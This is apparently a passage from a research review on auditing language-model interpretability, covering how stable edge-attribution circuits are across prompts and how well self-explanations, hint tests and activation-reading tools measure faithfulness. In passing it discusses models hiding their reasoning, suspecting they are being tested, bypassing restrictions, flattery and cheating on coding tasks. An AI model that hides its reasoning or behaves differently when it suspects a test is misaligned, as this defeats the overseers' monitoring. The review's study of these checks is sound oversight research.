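A circuit for a task usually consists of the edges with the highest average scores over many prompts, so it depends on how much those scores vary.

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small by patching every edge. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, which adds errors of its own, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An exact score has no sampling error for a given pair of prompts, so the variation in the exact scores reflects real differences between prompts.

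When an edge's standard deviation is as large as its mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts brings the standard error down to about 3% of the mean. An error this small can still change which edges are included near the cutoff, where many have similar averages.

Suppose there is room for one more edge in the circuit, and two candidates have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95. Each edge's score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. If their errors are independent, we would pick the wrong edge 36% of the time with 100 prompts, 13% with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

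### How much the circuits overlap

To see what this does to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They found a circuit with each one and compared the circuits in pairs, using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

If two circuits of 100 edges each share 72 edges, the index is 72/128, or 0.56, which was the average over all tasks and models. For an index of 0.80, they would need to share about 89.

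The researchers also tried new datasets from the same source and paraphrased prompts, which gave averages of 0.79 and 0.80.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
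| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only one of the eight combinations in the table meets this criterion. They describe the threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss it. Nothing in their data shows that circuits become trustworthy at 0.8 rather than at some other value.

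A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. When the researchers varied the settings of the search on Llama Instruct, the indirect-object circuits had only 3 to 12 edges. If two circuits of seven edges share six of them, their index is 6/8 = 0.75, which is already below the threshold.

Stability is also a poor measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model's answers. On verb agreement, the ordinary Llama model's circuits had an index of 0.66, about the same as GPT-2 small's circuits on the indirect-object task. But the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 80% of prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small, so an auditor should report both the index and the rate of disagreement.

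The bootstrap takes little compute if the auditor saves every edge's score on every prompt, because each new dataset then only requires averaging the saved scores again. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the scores come to about 32 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop.

### Why resampling scored worse than paraphrasing

Drawing from the same prompts again changes a circuit more than rewriting them does, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, while the choice of individual edges is sensitive to sampling noise, but their comparison doesn't establish this.

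The averages don't all cover the same tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Leaving that task out widens the gap between the averages, which become 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Repeated prompts don't explain the gap either. A bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which is how the method approximately reproduces the variation between fresh samples. If an edge's score has a standard deviation of σ across prompts, two bootstrap averages over n prompts typically differ by about σ × √(2/n), and so do the averages of two fresh datasets of that size. The two tests should therefore give similar overlap if the datasets have the same size and come from the same population.

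On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test, but on only 15% with new datasets and 16% with paraphrases. Resampling alone is unlikely to make a circuit that much worse, so the datasets probably differed in some other way. The original prompts may have been fewer or more varied than the new ones, and either difference would lower the overlap.

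Paraphrasing may also have a built-in advantage, because much of the variation between prompts cancels out if the new prompts keep the same names and objects. A fair comparison would use the same number of prompts from the same source in all three tests. Until someone runs that comparison, the bootstrap result is a reason to distrust circuits from a single dataset, but the paraphrase result is only weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

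### A scoring rule with less noise

Some of the instability comes from the approximation, which researchers can improve. The older method, EAP-IG, can rank edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues' refinement, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in activation.

In one of their examples, the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in three steps, and an edge's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The gradient is 1 in the first and last steps and 0 in the middle one, so the edge's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, which is what CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, which gives 1.11. It would therefore rank this edge above one with a true effect of 1.

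Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a plain sum of separate branches. Branches in a real network interact, so they also tested it on GPT-2 and EleutherAI's open Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits, keeping different templates apart. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

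CEAP makes it more likely that two researchers with different samples will find the same circuit, but the circuits it found were not consistently more faithful to the full model.

### Extreme scores from small denominators

Even a circuit that works well on average can score terribly on single prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless and comes from the definition of the score:

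unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's change in M / full model's change in M|

M is the model's preference for the right kind of answer, and the change in M is from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Suppose a circuit's change in M differs from the full model's by 0.1. The unfaithfulness is 0.1 if the full model's change is 1.0, but 20 if the full model's change is 0.005.

On one verb-agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 for a larger circuit, even though adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model. The small circuit probably matched the full model closely by luck. Across prompts, the unfaithfulness ratio was usually worst where the full model's change was small, but the raw difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where that change was large.

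Another cause, besides division, is that importance is spread more evenly over the model's edges when it responds weakly to a prompt, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. A small difference between the circuit and the full model can also change the answer. If the full model's preference is 0.02 and the circuit's is −0.08, they differ by only 0.1 but favour different answers. An auditor who wants to predict answers should count such reversals separately.

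For a whole dataset, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes across prompts before dividing, so that a few prompts with weak responses can't dominate the result.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If a circuit doubled the effect on half the prompts and removed it on the other half, its total would be zero, which is a perfect score. Also reporting the average size of the plain difference would reveal these errors.

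### Circuits for different templates

Different prompts produce different circuits, and a better formula can't explain why. Wu and colleagues separately found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts drawn from many templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups.

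In the template "The book on the table", the model has to carry information from "book" past another noun to predict the verb. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that governs the verb comes last, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. The model is therefore unlikely to use exactly the same edges for both templates.

Other tasks also showed differences between templates, but not always such clear groups. In the greater-than task, Wu and colleagues sorted prompts by the decade of the first year, and most of the circuits formed a continuum.

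They also tested whether one prompt's circuit works on another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. The two circuits shared about 164 edges, which is ten times what chance would produce but less than a quarter of either circuit.

| | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
|---|---|---|
| M in the full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
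| M with the prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| M with the other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The transfer worked fairly well in one direction and failed in the other. Wu and colleagues interpret the −0.22 as a sign that the transferred circuit pushes the model towards the wrong verb form. The circuit may instead have restored too little. That would also leave M negative, because the test starts from the corrupted prompt, which should itself favour the wrong form. Comparing −0.22 with M on the corrupted prompt would show which explanation is right. Either way, the circuit fails to explain the second prompt.

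Even simpler models can use different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues tested sparse models, in which training had forced most weights to zero. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a program with the right quotation mark. The average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates but also more between different tasks, so they may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

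Even so, an overlap of 0.31 is well above chance. These circuits contained about 5% of all edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.31 share nearly half their edges. Different templates can therefore use different circuits that partly overlap.

### One circuit for each prompt

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns with a different method, ACC++, in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For each attention head, ACC++ identifies the earlier components whose signals made the head attend to a particular word. It needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, so the differences it finds can't come from how someone constructed the prompt pairs.

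The researchers made 3,000 indirect-object prompts from 15 wordings, with 100 prompts for each wording in each of two name orders. The name the model should write comes first in one order, as in "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", and second in the other. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by overlap.

The groups depended on the model:

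- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, one for each name order.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither feature separated them cleanly. Circuits for the same wording were hardly more alike than circuits picked from the whole dataset.

For GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues propose a reason for the split. When the correct name comes second, four attention heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the model seems to rely on more general cues about position and parallel structure. The same late head copies the name to the output in both cases, but it responds to very different signals.

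The evidence for the families is stronger than the evidence for this account of them, which relies on descriptions of the signals written by a language model. Only 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small and 31% of those for Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether they fit their signals better than random text did.

How different the circuits look also depends on which parts of them are compared. When Franco and colleagues compared only which heads and MLPs appeared, the families were hard to see. They became clearer when the comparison included connections, and clearest when it included the signal each connection carried. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a model has one circuit for the task if one compared only the heads and the other also compared how the heads were used.

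### Noise or a blend of mechanisms?

Méloux and colleagues mostly describe the instability as an estimation problem, which suggests using more prompts and better scores. Another explanation, from Franco and colleagues, is that different prompts use different circuits, so averaging blends them into one that may not describe any prompt.

An edge's scores can vary because the edge matters more on some prompts than on others, or because of errors in the approximation. The amount of variation alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose an edge scores 1 on every prompt with one name order and 0 on every prompt with the other. Over an equal mix, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. An edge that matters equally for both orders could have the same standard deviation because of approximation errors.

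A stable circuit doesn't rule out a blend of two mechanisms either. With 1,000 prompts, the average in this example has a standard error of only 0.016, so new samples with the same mix would give nearly the same average, and the circuit could easily pass the 0.8 threshold. It would still change on prompts with only one name order.

An experiment with two templates could test whether circuits differ because of sampling noise or because the model uses different mechanisms for the two templates. The auditor draws two separate samples of 100 prompts from each template, then repeats this with 1,000 and 10,000 prompts. At each sample size, the auditor finds a circuit of the same size on every sample and measures how much the circuits overlap within and between templates. If the differences are only noise, both overlaps should rise towards 1 as the samples grow. If the mechanisms differ, overlap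 within each template should approach 1, while overlap between templates should level off at a lower value.

This is practical for a small model. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps per prompt. At the speeds assumed earlier, scoring 40,000 prompts would take about 67 hours on one processor, and the smaller samples can reuse those scores.

Lower overlap between templates would not necessarily mean that the network handles them differently, because it may contain several routes that do the same job. Méloux and colleagues point out that several circuits may fit the data equally well even with unlimited prompts. In their greater-than test on Llama Instruct, one setting gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave a circuit of 28, with 3 edges in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts.

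That example isn't conclusive, since equal errors may only mean that both circuits explain equally little. On the indirect-object task, five of the seven settings gave an error of exactly 69%, with circuits of 3 to 12 edges, which may be too small to affect the output much.

For each template, the auditor should therefore also disable the edges that appear only in its circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact. If this harms answers to that template but not to the other in both cases, the model depends on different parts for the two. If it harms neither, the model probably used other routes instead, and the difference between the circuits matters less.

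For GPT-2 small, the existing evidence favours distinct mechanisms over noise as the reason circuits differ between prompts. Noise in single-prompt scores would make all circuits look different, but Wu and colleagues found strong overlap within groups of templates. Franco and colleagues also found such groups using an unrelated method, although on a different task. There is also sampling noise, which CEAP reduces. Using more prompts makes the average more precise, but the average still won't describe prompts on which the model uses a different mechanism.

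### Guarantees against changes in the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer something stronger than a measured overlap: a guarantee that small changes to the dataset won't change the circuit. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability, and find a circuit with those that remain.
2. Repeat this many times, and count how often each edge appears.
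3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a chosen share of the circuits, such as 90%. Rule it out if it is absent from more than 90%. Otherwise, make no decision about it and leave it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r changes, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − threshold) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

The formula comes from the chance that a random subset leaves out every changed prompt. If r prompts change, that chance is (deletion probability)ʳ. Subsets that leave them all out still produce the same circuits, so an edge's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − (deletion probability)ʳ. An edge that started above 90% stays above half as long as that drop is no more than 40 percentage points. The method estimates the shares from a limited number of subsets, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

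For a dataset of 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 90%, the formula gives:

| Deletion probability | Average prompts per subset | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 50 |

Extending the guarantee to more changes in the prompt set requires smaller subsets, which give noisier circuits and leave more edges undecided. A completely new sample would replace all 1,000 prompts, and covering that many changes would require subsets averaging less than one prompt. The guarantee therefore can't replace a test on new data.

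Anani and colleagues report that the method also improves the circuits. On GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary circuits, with equal or better accuracy. On image models, they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. These are the largest gains, but they suggest that many edges that vary with the sample weren't needed.

However, certification can't detect that different prompts use different mechanisms. Suppose 5% of the prompts use an edge that scores 1 on them and 0 on all others. Its average score is 0.05, so nearly every subset will exclude it, and the method may certify that the edge is not part of the circuit. That conclusion is stable but wrong for the prompts that depend on the edge. Running the procedure separately on each family of prompts would avoid this error, provided the auditor knows the families.

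### How far a claim about a circuit can reach

Wu and colleagues conclude from the differences between templates that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can express the task in endless ways. If so, researchers who alter a known circuit to change a model's behaviour can't be sure what will happen with an unfamiliar wording.

Prompts with different wordings can share similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, 15 wordings and two name orders produced only two main families of circuits. Franco and colleagues therefore propose explaining one family at a time, representing each by the circuit most similar to the others in it. If the circuits for new wordings keep falling into known families, a few circuits could cover most of a task.

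To test this, an auditor can use prompts from ten of the fifteen templates to find the families. The auditor then assigns each prompt from the other five templates to the nearest family and checks whether that family's representative circuit predicts the model's behaviour. Testing on new prompts from the same ten templates would only show that the circuit still works when names and objects change.

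Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This could help researchers group prompts the way the model does, but it makes the question of generalisation circular, because a circuit then holds across its whole task by definition. The auditor still has to find out which prompts belong to the task. It is better to identify them by something visible in the prompt, such as the order of the names, and then test the claim on prompts nobody has traced.

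Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models with fewer than three billion parameters and from short prompts with one-word answers. Circuits were harder to summarise in the larger models. Llama's varied more than GPT-2 small's, and Gemma's didn't form clean families. These models differ in more than size, so it is far from certain that circuits become harder to summarise as models grow. A 1,000-token patient description also has no template to sort it by, and many of its details could change which circuit the model uses. For prompts like that, it is safest to claim only that a circuit holds for the prompts it was tested on and for new ones drawn at random from the same source.

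## Do checks of self-explanations stay informative on thousands of prompts?

Auditors can easily collect thousands of self-explanations, because the target model writes one when asked and no tracing is needed. Some findings about self-explanations require samples that large. But some tests measure the wrong thing, and running them on more prompts makes the results more precise without correcting the error.

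### Measuring whether explanations help prediction

The NSG of Mayne and colleagues is the net share of a predictor's errors on related questions that explanations remove. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the predictors were right 70.4% of the time without explanations and 81.2% with them. Per 10,000 predictions, explanations reduced errors from 2,963 to 1,881, a net drop of 1,082, so the NSG is 1,082/2,963, or 36.5%.

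Dividing by the errors accounts for some models being easier to predict than others. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 7.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus was easier to predict without explanations, so both models have an NSG of 28.4%.

The questions came from seven public datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh, Moral Machines, is a collection of dilemmas about whom a car should spare. The researchers turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question. In the first six datasets, the related question came from another real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as the medically inconsistent patients an earlier method produced when the researchers tried it on the breast cancer data.

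The table shows results for six of the 18 target models, averaged over the five predictors and all 7,000 pairs, with 95% intervals for the NSG. The last column gives the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | NSG | Interval | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11.0% | 9.1% to 13.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 15.4% to 19.5% | 12.9% |
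| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 25.6% to 30.8% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 28.1% to 33.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 32.3% to 37.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 32.6% to 37.4% | 6.2% |

Across all 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

### What the large sample revealed

With 40 pairs instead of 7,000, these intervals would be about 13 times as wide (√(7,000/40) ≈ 13). The 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B would be uncertain by about 26 points either way, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the model's explanations helped.

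The intervals are narrow enough to compare models of different sizes. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose with each increase in size, from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 17.5% to 36.5% between the two smallest models and then levelled off. Size made no consistent difference among the commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.8%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, and Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%.

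The large sample also contained enough failures to look for patterns in them. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. For GPT-5.2, about 540 of the 7,000 pairs met this definition, and a sample of 40 would have contained about three.

For each feature, the researchers divided the rate of misleading explanations among pairs in which the feature changed by the rate among pairs in which it stayed the same. In the breast cancer data, the ratio was 1.83 for radiation therapy and close to 1 for the tumour's degree of malignancy, even though malignancy affected the answers most. In the income data, the ratio was above 1 for education (the paper gives both 1.4 and 1.6) and close to 1 for sex, race and age, so there is no sign that the models were concealing social bias on this task.

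A notebook experiment would have been too small to find these patterns. Suppose 7% of explanations are misleading when a feature stays the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 1.83 times as high when the feature changes, an auditor needs about 410 independent pairs in which it changed and 410 in which it didn't. Detecting a rate 1.1 times as high would take about 22,000 of each.

Checking explanations under rare conditions also takes a large sample. Each target model rated its confidence in its answer as high, medium or low, and the rating was low in only 2% of cases, so a sample of 40 would include about one low-confidence answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when confidence was low and by 11.9 points when it was high.

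### What the average hides

Averaged over all models, the NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes data but 6.0% on Moral Machines. The differences were even larger for single models. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on Moral Machines (interval −44.9% to −17.4%), which means predictors were wrong more often with its explanations of moral choices than without them. The other Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models also scored significantly below zero there.

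In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. Anyone relying on that principle would have expected it to drive on again when the researchers swapped the genders, but it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much the same way on this question.

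The result also depends on the kind of question. On 2,013 pairs made from written questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the main datasets. The NSG also fell when the two questions in a pair differed in more features, so an auditor can raise or lower the score by choosing closer or more distant pairs.

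The figure for misleading explanations also needs care, because it includes errors that the explanation may not have caused. On some pairs the predictors would have been wrong anyway, and on others the target happened to give an unusual answer. A better figure would count only pairs on which most predictors were right before they read the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests cover only yes-or-no questions about tabular data, and that nobody has worked out how to extend the NSG to free text. They also describe the NSG as an average-case measure, which may give too little assurance where a single failure could be serious. None of their tasks gave the models an obvious reason to hide their reasoning, so a good score doesn't show that a model would explain itself honestly if it had a reason not to.

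They report that Hong and Roth (2026) also found positive results in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which covered one subject area and used a language model to write the related questions. This agreement makes it less likely that the benefit comes only from using table records, but two positive averages don't rule out failures on particular tasks, like those on Moral Machines.

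### When models stop following hints

Cue tests have a different weakness. They work only on models that follow planted hints. In a forum post about the NSG study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They write that Claude Opus 4 had started to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They quote that model's system card, the safety report published with it: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

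Having fewer usable cases makes a test more expensive and can also bias its result. Suppose a hint really changes a model's answer on 788 of 4,000 prompts, and the model fails to acknowledge the hint in a quarter of those cases, or 197. On another 12 prompts, the answer moves to the hinted option by chance. The hint didn't cause these changes, so the model has nothing to acknowledge, but the test still records 12 mismatches. The measured rate is 209/800, or 26%, close to the true rate of 25%.

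A newer model follows the hint on only 8 prompts and fails to acknowledge it on 2 of them. Adding the same 12 chance switches gives 14 mismatches in 20 cases, or 70%. The new model acknowledges the hints it follows at the same rate as the old one, but its mismatch rate is much higher because it follows fewer hints.

With 400,000 prompts, the auditor would find 1,400 mismatches in 2,000 cases, or 70%, with an interval from 68% to 72%, even though the true rate would still be 25%. To correct this, the auditor first needs to run every prompt a second time without the hint and count how often the answer moves to the hinted option anyway. Subtracting those cases gives an estimate of 25%, with a margin of about 10 points. With only 4,000 prompts, the corrected estimate would be too noisy to use, so a very large sample is worth having here, but only after the auditor has added the second run. At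 the earlier price of 5.5 cents per answer with reasoning, the three runs of each prompt would cost $66,000.

Cue tests are still informative for some models. Young's test of 12 open-weight models, described earlier, found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. But success on these tests may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

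Karvonen and colleagues also describe Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Mythos 5. In them, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for behaviours such as an unspoken suspicion that a situation was a test. These are case studies of particular behaviours, so they don't give the overall rate that the cue test was meant to measure.

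The NSG doesn't depend on misleading the model, since even an excellent model should change its answer when relevant facts change. But stronger predictors could still weaken its signal. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, they raised it from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The comparison is rough because Gemini's figures cover fewer pairs.

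### Testing interpretability tools with CHIVE

CHIVE, the pipeline described earlier, works on real prompts, so it doesn't depend on planted hints. It samples responses, screens them for unexpected behaviour, investigates the causes by editing the prompt, and verifies the results. In the screening step, an investigating model rates how unexpected each behaviour is from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses. In the last step, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the evaluation data include only investigations that score at least 8.

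Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat the resulting explanations as correct, because many probably leave something out. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The false claims are hard to spot because they come from hypotheses the investigator thought worth testing.

For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers kept only claims with a concrete cause and balanced the true and false ones, which left 1,637. They then removed effects that didn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, leaving the 1,294 test items mentioned earlier.

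Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true, once with the transcript alone and once with each of three tools that read the target's activations. It could call a tool up to five times per claim. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

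| Tool | What it provides | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions about the activations | −0.005 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A description of each activation in words | −0.012 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features with labels | −0.005 |

The researchers also varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call covered. The resulting changes ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They found no benefit with a second target model, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions, or on the claims they had filtered out. Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools and found none.

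Sample size matters for a negative result like this. If the true AUROC is 0.80 and half the claims are true, the standard error with 40 independent claims is about 0.07, so a useful tool could look useless. With 1,294 claims, the standard error is about 0.012. Claims from the same investigation aren't fully independent, which raises the standard error somewhat, but comparing the agents on the same claims makes the estimated difference between them more precise.

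The tools sometimes helped. For the random-number function with misleading parameter names, the autoencoder described the model as probably generating a number between "min" and "max", which pointed to the right cause. In other cases, the output misled the agent or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The autoencoder explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims.

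Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why this doesn't settle the tools' value in practice. Anyone who can run the target model could try the edit, but Anthropic mostly uses the tools where no such check exists. Most behaviours in the test were also simple, such as a coding mistake, and more sophisticated ones may leave clearer traces in the activations. Many findings in system cards concern what a model believed at the time, rather than what it would have done after an edit.

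In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, one of its authors calls the study a fair test that made him less confident in the tools. But he had expected them to help most where behavioural tests are difficult. For example, testing whether a model avoided serious harm only because it suspected it was being tested would require a realistic scenario in which it could do serious harm, and such scenarios are hard to build.

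These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work. Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about beliefs often imply a prediction. For example, a report that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it believed it wasn't allowed to bypass it. They therefore treat causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and recommend stating what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

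*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also compares an activation oracle with a separate model that read only the transcripts, using five tests of behaviour such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks. The oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, and the separate model had 0.828. The separate model was more capable than the target model, so it may have scored higher because it was better at reading transcripts. One of the five tests had only 40 transcripts, too few to support much of a conclusion by itself.

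### Longer explanations and higher scores

A model could pass the word-insertion test every time by repeating the whole prompt in its explanation. To prevent this, researchers can instead calculate the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

correlation = (h − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m)))

Here h is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, f is the share of other words they mention, p is the share of inserted words that are influential, and m is the share of all inserted words they mention. Repeating every word no longer helps, because that makes h and f equal.

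Explanation length still affects the score. Suppose a tenth of the inserted words change the answer, and an auditor asks the same model for brief explanations and then for thorough ones.

| | Brief | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of words that changed the answer | 30% | 92% |
| Mentions of words that didn't | 5% | 60% |
| Correlation | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The original test scores thorough explanations much higher than brief ones, while the correlation scores brief ones higher. Yet the model may have equally accurate information in both cases about which words mattered.

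*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in real data. The study tested 31 pretrained models, which imitated human-written explanations, and 31 versions trained to follow instructions. Each of the three datasets had 20,000 insertions. The instruction-trained models scored best on the correlation for one dataset, and the pretrained models scored best for another. In both cases, the better-scoring group wrote shorter explanations.

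More insertions wouldn't have resolved this. Siegel and colleagues instead asked the instruction-trained models for explanations of different lengths and plotted h against f. The two groups often lay close to the same curve, so length accounted for much of the apparent difference. Even on this comparison, larger models mentioned more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that didn't.

The test has other flaws that a larger sample can't fix. It checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word itself, so it misses synonyms and counts a sentence that calls the word irrelevant. And if the prompt already contains one sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second may not change the answer, even if the model would have relied on the second reason had it been the only one.

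Length may matter for the NSG too. Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen 3 models' explanations for users with their chains of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, but the explanations gave a higher NSG every time, perhaps only because they stated the important factors more clearly. To separate the effect of length from that of content, an auditor could have the model summarise its chain of thought in 135 words and test the summary.

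### Asking a model what would change its answer

Models do worse when they have to describe the exact change that would reverse their answer. Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would make the risk low, and the model outputs a pressure of 110. The doctor can check this by running the model again with the same patient details and the new pressure.

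*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne) describes such a test of seven models on three datasets. The researchers first collected each model's answer for every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse an answer. When they asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was often much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such change, the models usually suggested one too small to reverse the answer.

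This is compatible with a positive NSG. An explanation that blood pressure mattered can help someone predict the answers for other patients, even if the model can't correctly state the pressure at which its answer would change. But a doctor who treats a patient to reach the stated pressure needs it to be right.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about large models. They asked ten open models to edit a film review or a pair of sentences just enough to reverse their own classification of the text. The share of edits that did so rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and most edits stayed close to the original text.

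Kalyvas and colleagues say that requiring an edit to stay close to the original is weaker than requiring the smallest possible edit. Their test can't show whether a smaller edit would have been enough, because nobody can try every possible version of a film review, and using more reviews wouldn't change that. The table-based test can detect the failure that Mayne describes because it covers every possible input, which is practical only for small, artificial tasks.

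Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits then overlapped more with the passages people considered important, but reversed the answer less often. An auditor who scored only the overlap with human judgement would choose the less faithful method.

### Choosing what to add

A control can show how much of a score comes from the property an auditor wants to measure. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Explanations from other families therefore achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of self-explanations.

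This is probably because predictors overpredict changes when they have no explanation. When the target's answer stayed the same, Gemma 3 27B wrongly predicted a change 29.9% of the time without explanations and 14.5% with them. Any sensible argument for the first answer may correct some of this bias. Models may also reach their answers in similar ways, in which case another model's explanation could be accurate too. Either way, most of the NSG isn't evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

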